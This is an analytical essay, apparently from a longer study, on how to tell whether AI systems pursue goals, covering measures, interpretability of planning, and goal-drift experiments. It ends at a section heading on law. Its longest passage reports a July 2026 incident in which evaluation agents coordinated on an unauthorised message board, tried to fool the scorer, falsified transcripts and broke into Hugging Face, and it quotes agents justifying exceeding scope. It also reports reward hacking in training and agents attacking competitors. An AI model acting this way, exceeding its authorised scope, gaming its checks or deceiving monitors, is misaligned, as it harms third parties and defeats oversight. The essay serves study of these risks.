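The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when we can say that something has a goal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described how we can predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to do whatever serves those wants. People who play against a chess program have no idea what its code does, but they expect it to take an undefended queen because that would help it win. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as the claim that we can ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Dennett thought there was nothing more to having a goal than being reliably predictable in this way.

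The rival description is that a trained network is a bundle of learned rules, each linking a pattern in the input to a response. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from chess. A network might learn to play knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, purely from how they look on the board, without considering any later move. The paper also cites evidence that networks of the type used in language models tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which gives the rule description some support.

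### What the two descriptions predict

In familiar situations, we would expect the same behaviour from a system whether it has a goal or follows a set of rules. For example, the robot vacuum that learned to drive to the window might have the goal of reaching the window, or it might follow two rules: it turns left at the sofa, then drives forward until it hits a wall. We couldn't tell which from its behaviour in the flats where it trained.

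If a customer moves the sofa, a robot following the rules goes to the wrong wall, while a robot with the goal still finds the window. If a box blocks the usual route, the first robot keeps pushing against it, while the second looks for a way round. We can also test for a goal by changing what the behaviour leads to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) notes that psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour partly by this test, because habits respond relatively little to changes in the value of the outcome. The overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for sugar that had made them ill were acting from habit in this sense.

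The difference matters for safety because trying to stop a system often puts it in a new situation. Closing a door will stop a robot that only follows the two rules, but a robot with the goal may try another door.

If the robot drives round the box, the sceptic can reply that it may also have learned a rule for going round boxes, and can always add more rules like this. With enough rules, the sceptic can predict everything that the goal predicts, but the goal is a much shorter way to make the same predictions, so by Dennett's standard the robot has it. The objection is therefore strongest where a system fails to cope with change, and whether a system has a goal becomes a matter of degree.

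### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the opposite side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

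$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

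The same kind of experiment distinguishes final goals from subgoals. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese at random times, regardless of where it is standing. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it had cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

This definition excludes things that produce an outcome by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very effectively, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The definition also excludes a thermostat on its own, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room got cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

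Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Most trained policies would change only if engineers retrained them, so a policy with fixed weights generally isn't an agent by this definition, but the policy and its training process together are.

This makes the definition an unreliable guide to safety if we apply it only to the finished policy. If the command for "right" began to move the CoinRun agent left, the agent would presumably keep using it and so fail the test. Yet it skilfully reached a place nobody wanted it to reach. Including the training process doesn't solve the problem. Training would have produced an agent that ran left if the coins had been on the left, so the test identifies the coin as the goal. Like Butlin's account, it identifies what training rewarded but doesn't predict where the finished agent will go.

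Language models are different because they can read about a change. If a prompt explains that a command now does the opposite of what it used to, a capable model can adjust while its weights stay fixed. It can therefore pass the test, at least for changes it learns about in words. The grader gap relies on a similar idea, since it measures whether a model acts differently when it has different beliefs about what its grader rewards.

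The test can also reveal influence that designers thought they had ruled out. Other researchers had proposed a recommendation system that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from past users' clicks. If recommendations affected people's opinions differently, those clicks would change, and so would the model and the system's recommendations. The system may therefore be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers chose the reward to prevent this.

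The result depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. The proof that the method identifies agents correctly also assumes that agents always choose the best available action, which real systems often don't do.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we assume that it acts at random. They represent the goal by a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value, and define

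$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The policy $\pi_\beta$ belongs to an imaginary agent that pursues $U$ with a level of competence $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always takes the best action. The formula uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real system best, so that a clumsy agent can still get credit for having a goal. (MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", because the imaginary agent is as random as its level of success allows.)

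Take an agent that can move only towards a goal or away from it, and that moves towards it 90% of the time. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and missing it −1. The imaginary agent moves towards the goal with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

which equals 0.9 when $\beta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The average log probability that it gives to the real agent's moves is

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.325.$$

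Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.693$. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An agent that always moved towards the goal would score the maximum of 0.69, one that did so 80% of the time would score 0.19, and one that chose by coin toss would score 0.

The score measures evidence, which adds up over many decisions. Over ten such moves, a record of nine towards the goal and one away is about 40 times as probable for an agent that pursues the goal with 90% reliability as for one that moves at random. An agent that moves away from the goal 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because such consistent avoidance is also unlikely to happen by chance. An agent always scores 0 for outcomes it can't affect.

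Researchers who don't know a system's goal can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a rewarded area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the rewarded area, the agent's score for the official reward fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by luck. But the search still found a utility function with a high score, one that rewarded only the nearest squares of the area. The agent always went to those squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one its designers had set.

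Subgoals can look just like final goals on this measure. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcomes as for the later one. An agent working towards something next week will therefore also appear to have a goal for tomorrow. This helps people detect a long-term goal early, but they can't tell from the score alone what the agent's final goal is.

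The score only compares behaviour with random action, so a high score doesn't refute the sceptic. A mouse whose only rule is to move to the side where the smell is stronger would find the cheese every time and score the full 0.69. To tell whether a mouse is following this rule or pursuing the cheese as a goal, we would have to put it in a situation where the two lead to different moves, for example by blocking the direct path. Likewise, in CoinRun's training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would score equally well.

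The score also depends on which outcome is measured. Any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative. A low score may only mean that the system was pursuing an outcome nobody measured. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that behavioural measures also work poorly with vague goals, uncertainty and several agents acting at once. Looking inside the network can help with some of these problems.

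### Plans in a network without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game through reinforcement learning, without any built-in planner or model of how the game works. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggests planning, but complicated learned rules might have the same effect. So the researchers looked for plans inside the network:

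1. They guessed that the network would represent, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They made a similar guess about the agent's own movements.
2. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these future moves from the 32 numbers that each layer of the network stores for each square. It did far better than a probe that saw only the board, so the network had probably already worked out the moves.
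3. They drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to join up into routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions of its later moves kept improving, as if it were refining a plan.
4. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent "never step here" on the short route and a move onto the long one.

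After the fourth step, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer the researchers altered. Random changes of similar strength had this effect in only 28% to 34% of levels. Making the agent push a box along a longer route was less reliable, working in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with only 4% to 32% for random changes. This is hard to explain if the network merely reacts to the board, because the researchers did not alter the board.

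The decoded plans also adapted to unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appeared partway through. But Sokoban suits this kind of study because the network's layout matches the grid square by square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

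*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network trained on the same game. Strong activity in a particular channel at one square means a box there will move in a particular direction. The network's connections extend such paths one step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

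Each of these connections works like a simple local rule, and together they search for a route. The network therefore has a plan, even though it consists of learned rules, as the sceptic says. A conventional chess program also looks ahead by following simple instructions.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. The researchers studied the network alone, which processes each position once and outputs the move it rates highest. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker one didn't, because these were more likely to require looking ahead.

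In one example, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. The researchers replaced the network's activity on a single square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this on the square where the winning side's second move would land (here, the rook's destination), the network became much less likely to find the correct first move. The average effect in one middle layer was enough to cut that move's probability from 50% to 13%. Aside from the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, the most important other square had a much smaller effect, enough to cut the probability from 50% to about 37%.

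A simple probe could also read the winning side's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The part of the network that moves information between squares has about 1.5 million numbers, and the researchers found one that linked the later move to the first. Setting it to zero seriously hurt the network's performance in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

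These results show look-ahead along one line of play, in unusually difficult positions, in a game that rewards it. They don't establish exactly how Leela looks ahead or whether it compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned general preferences among moves can override its look-ahead, so a network may work out the consequences of a move and still choose based on those preferences.

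### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined behavioural tests of a language model with probes of its internal representations. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a small open model from OpenAI. It had to reach a goal square in a maze one move at a time, using a text map. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. But rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model relying on rules tied to particular layouts.

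Some mazes had a locked door, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key from one of them in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, training gave the model a tendency to seek keys, which conflicted with the goal in its prompt, and the sceptic's description fits this tendency better than it fits the rest of the model's behaviour.

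Researchers trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58% would have been right in the reconstructed one. A model heading for the goal with an inaccurate internal map would make mistakes like these. Some of the matches must be due to chance, though, because there are only four directions to choose from. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right in the real maze and 82.5% in the reconstructed one, so the probe evidently missed some of the information the model had about the maze.

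Another probe, designed to read the model's planned moves, predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned in writing, and 42% of the time from activity recorded before. The best probe predicted the next five moves in the correct order only 7% of the time, though random guessing would succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than in Sokoban or chess. The researchers could alter the model's choices only by changing its internal activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had placed their probes had no effect. The maps and plans might therefore be by-products that the model doesn't rely on, or the model might store them in too many places for a small change to matter.

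### Using abilities for a given goal

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues separate these by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, so it needs several to get a reliable height. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 18, and the model's actual towers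 average 17. The model's score is $(17-15)/(18-15)$, or about 0.67.

Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and all of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then took one per block. Urging a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but didn't eliminate it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Current agents would probably score higher on these tasks, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before and current agents complete much longer tasks.

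A model with a low score may still be strongly pursuing a goal, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that neglected its task to pursue another goal would score just as low as one that pursued nothing.

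### Whether the tests need to know where the goal came from

None of these tests depends on who or what supplied the goal. MacDermott and colleagues' formula works for any utility function, and their search would find the same one whether a designer had written it, training had produced it by accident or the system had chosen it. Everitt and colleagues take the goal from the prompt only because that is the goal they want to study, and their formula would work for any result they could score. The probes read a plan from the network's present activity, however the plan arose.

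Kenton and colleagues' definition comes closest to being an exception, because whether a fixed policy passes can depend on whether we count its training as part of the system. That choice sets the system's boundary, but the test is still to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it responds.

A system's history also suggests which goals to test for, as it did in CoinRun. Without such clues, researchers may never try the situation that would expose the wrong goal.

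Two systems with the same network would get the same results on all of these tests, even if people had given one the goal and the other had chosen it for itself. This weakens the claim that people can tell whether a system set its own objective. To tell the two systems apart, people would need records of how each was trained and instructed.

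## Language-model agents that were given a task

People usually give a language-model agent its task in a few sentences and then leave it to work for hours or days. The agent may act in unintended ways because the task was badly specified, because it adopted a harmful subgoal while working, or because of a tendency it acquired in training. In practice, these causes mix. Researchers have tried to study some of them in simulated workplaces, and in July 2026 the causes combined in an incident that nobody had designed as an experiment.

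### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to an assigned goal when their surroundings give them reasons to abandon it. Each agent managed a portfolio at an invented investment firm. Its system prompt gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent bought and sold stocks over 30 simulated quarters, while news articles reported that rival funds were doing better and stakeholders emailed to complain about the fund's direction. None of the messages included an instruction to change the goal.

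The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with a run that had no such pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{no pressure}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. If it rose, they counted the drift as zero.

All four models, from 2024, drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A score above 0.9 means the agent put less than a tenth of its budget into profitable stocks. But the drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely. Much of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to an unclear instruction.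 A human manager who kept getting such emails might also conclude that the owners wanted something else.

A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back and sell its high-emission stocks. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones, which looks more like neglect than the competent pursuit of another goal. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for its goal at the end of the hardest runs, it usually named something close to the temporary one.

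To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single filler message of the same length. This removed most of the drift, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings. The more random strings an agent had in its history, the higher its drift score. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. The agents seem to have kept favouring profit because the earlier text showed them doing so, whereas a cleaning robot may keep opening a door because it has stored a value for that action.

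In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the first test with a more explicit prompt and found almost no drift in newer models, those from 2025. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason before they act drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

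In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers edited its original system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The researchers didn't announce the change, so an agent might have taken its own history as better evidence of what people wanted. Still, correcting an agent's objective halfway through a job could leave it competently pursuing the old one.

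(Drift isn't always for the worse. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room in which the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first.)

One objection is that these scenarios are contrived. Arike and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to deploy an agent with two such starkly opposed goals or put it under such constant pressure. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test has the same weakness. Experiments like these can show what an agent can do and which instructions prevent it, but not how often the behavior would occur in ordinary work.

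### Agents left without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents with no assigned task, which should be especially worrying if the danger begins when an AI sets its own goals. Szeider told agents built on six models, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each agent ran for ten cycles, starting each new cycle from its final note in the previous one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but do little else.

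In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it turned to philosophy. The choice depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent invented an algorithm based on ants' scent trails, wrote a program it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the program in text. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised in all three of its runs. None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its session ended.

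This is only mild evidence against the danger claim, because the runs were short and the agents had almost no way to do harm. The prompt also described each agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, which is itself a broad assignment. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues more generally that even a very vague system prompt constrains the goals an agent comes up with.

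The rest of the explanation must come from the models' training, as in the potion game. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 invented projects because their training strongly favoured finishing tasks.

Agents that do have a task can behave much worse. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in which Masumori and Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated world with scarce resources. The agents sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. This experiment differed from Szeider's in many ways besides the presence of a task, so the two don't show that tasks make agents dangerous, but they give no support to the idea that an agent is safe as long as somebody has told it what to do.

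### How a security test became an attack

The incident of July 2026 was unplanned. It began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI uses the test to measure how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. The agents were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

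Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks have no solution that uses the intended weakness. (Both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes get the flag by another route.)

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. One agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible, discovered that it could leave notes on a software service that all the agents shared, and posted a request for ideas. Other agents found the note and replied, and within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

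The impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board if it had allowed them to reason for longer.

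*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it. But some agents had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around it. One agent with an unusually large budget organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

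On 11 July, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found online and weaknesses in the company's software. They reached parts of its production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, and a week later OpenAI worked out that the attackers were probably its own agents. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer by then. Many of the agents, including the main organisers, had abruptly stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

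### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
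| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to learn how the scorer worked, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. According to OpenAI's report, however, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The agents could already calculate their flags, so a stolen answer would have added little, which fits the investigators' account better. But the two motives overlap, because records of earlier attempts might have revealed both a solution and how the scorer treated it.

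The figures in the table are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The evidence that the agents recognised they were exceeding their task is stronger, because it includes their own words. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a sample of transcripts, the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. An unclear instruction therefore doesn't explain the attack, although Google DeepMind could attribute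 Gemini's resistance to shutdown to one.

Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The veto held, even though the agents involved were working from a system that other agents had already hacked. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

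### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. About 95% of the agents that took part ran on an internal research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate training, so the findings about it come only from OpenAI.

The company found that training had rewarded behaviour much like that in the attack. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It exploited a weakness in the set-up to reach the original, copied it, and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the underlying system, changed the time, and earned a reward. Such probing of off-limits systems became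 more common over part of one training run.

Unauthorised messaging also began in training. In May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents to upload it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level over one training run, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this came from training with an official tool for working together, where cooperation had helped.

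These findings come from looking back over the models' reasoning and actions. Cheating was rewarded and the tendency to cheat grew in the same training run, as we would expect if the rewards caused the increase. Training a second copy of the model without those rewards and giving it the same test would provide stronger evidence of whether they did.

### Several mechanisms at once

The scoring had two faults. Many tasks had no known honest solution, and the scorer would have accepted a flag from any source. The second fault alone would have led to a quick and fairly harmless cheat, because an agent could have calculated its flag and submitted it. The agents went much further because they thought the scorer was stricter than it was. Adding a check on the flag's source might not have prevented the attack, since the agents already behaved as though that check existed.

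The break-in was also a subgoal. Anscombe's "Why?" question brings out the steps. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs. They wanted the records because these might show how the scorer worked, and they wanted to know that in order to pass. People had supplied only the last of these aims. The main organising agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to attack. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack, as we would expect if the attack was only a means. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.)

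Subgoals don't explain all of this behavior. Many agents couldn't clearly explain how the attack would help them, and joined in the hope that something useful would turn up. Two-thirds of the sample showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. This behavior is closer to the misguided power-seeking that Taylor described.

Other behaviour worked against the assigned task. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, so that others could learn about the scorer. One still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to end its run for the group's benefit. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agent had already seen its flag and believed this had spoiled its chances, so it may have thought it had little to lose. But other agents built tools or shared discoveries that could only help others. A tendency to cooperate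 learned in training explains this behaviour better than any plan for passing the test.

The agents' preoccupation with the scorer resembles reward-seeking. If it was reward-seeking, the habit had carried over from training into ExploitGym, an evaluation, where passing would presumably not have changed the models' weights. Nobody has reported measuring the grader gap in the internal model, which would help distinguish reward-seeking from simply trying to finish the task.

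### Whether the agents set their own objectives

On the origin reading, the agents' final goal was not their own, because people had told them to capture a flag. The goal of breaking into Hugging Face arose among the agents, but a quarter of the sample had received assignments from other agents, so for them even that goal came from outside. Anyone who wants to ban systems that set their own objectives would have to decide whether 1,200 cooperating agents count as one system or many.

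The selection reading fits more easily, because agents chose among the projects on the board and often switched when a more promising one appeared. They also revised their goals. The agents that sacrificed their own runs came closest to replacing the objective people had given them. The endorsement reading is the hardest to apply. Some agents described helping their peers as altruistic, while others recorded an ethical worry but carried on. Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether they held either attitude.

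The test would not have looked dangerous beforehand under any of these readings, because OpenAI was giving its agents a narrow, human-written task with a clear measure of success. Kaplan could fairly blame OpenAI for setting impossible tasks and for weak containment. But the instructions allowed only one route, and the agents took another. Hinton's account fits the incident better, because the agents do seem to have been concerned mainly with the goal they were given, and they pursued it at other people's expense.

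### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". In its view, the incident combined three unusual conditions: impossible tasks, models that keep trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. It also notes that the agents ran without the protections its customers get. In later experiments, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its products made models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

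The experiments on goal drift give this view some support. An explicit prompt greatly reduced drift there too, and seeing a history of another agent's bad behaviour caused some otherwise reliable models to drift. Agents new to the message board also found a long record of cheating, though they had much stronger reasons to join in than the trading agents did. The low cheating rate of OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that developers can also train against such behaviour.

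But several of the elements weren't rare. OpenAI's own timeline shows agents using improvised message boards from May onwards. In late June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run using one, and the person on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems by using material that the earlier agents had left behind. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards.

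The investigators were also concerned because the group achieved things that they think even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Another concern was their finding that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, which is somewhat reassuring, but a falsified transcript could mislead a human reader as easily as an automated one.

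One of the investigators, speaking only for herself, considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Her forecast is about capability. The incident is weaker evidence about what agents would try to do, since these agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

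"Outlier" seems a fair description of the attack's scale, but it fits the tendencies behind the attack less well, because OpenAI itself traced them to ordinary training. The company also admits that it can't ensure every problem in a very large training run is solvable in the intended way, so impossible tasks are hard to avoid.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, and it says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about their plans. They went to great lengths to disguise their actions from the scorer, but for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, they seemed to assume it wouldn't read their reasoning.

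## Goal-setting as a line in law and safety policy

A legal line can be useful even when it is imprecise. A voting age of eighteen works tolerably well, although people don't all mature at eighteen, because age and maturity usually go together and anyone can check a birth certificate. Similarly, a line based on who sets an AI system's objective would need to usually separate dangerous systems from safe ones, and people would need to be able to tell which side a system is on.

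### How "human-defined" left the definition

In May 2019, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as one that works for "a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023, its members removed "human-defined" and changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives".

The OECD said it made the change for technical accuracy. A developer programs an explicit objective directly into the system. An objective can also be implicit in rules that people write, or arise when a system can learn new objectives. A self-driving car may follow traffic rules without representing their purpose of protecting lives. Nobody explicitly programmed ChatGPT's objectives, which it acquired partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.

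The OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) acknowledges that when an objective is implicit in training data, the engineer may not know what it is. But it lists reinforcement learning systems among those with explicit, human-defined objectives. In the game CoinRun, that description fits the reward but not the agent's learned behavior, which was to run past the coin.

The same text states that an AI system's objective-setting "can always be traced back to a human" who began its development. It adds that some systems can develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. Both statements can be true if tracing an objective to someone means only that they started the process that led to it. In that sense, the attack on Hugging Face traces back to OpenAI, although nobody there chose it. But every AI system's objective traces back to a human in this sense, so a rule against systems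 that set their own objectives would apply to none of them.

The U.S. Code (2024) still has the 2019 wording, which covers any system that "can" make predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives, whatever else the system does. It therefore probably covers the kind of machine that Suleyman and Schmidt warn about, one whose objectives no human defined, although a strict reading might seem to exclude it.

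### The wording in Europe and New York

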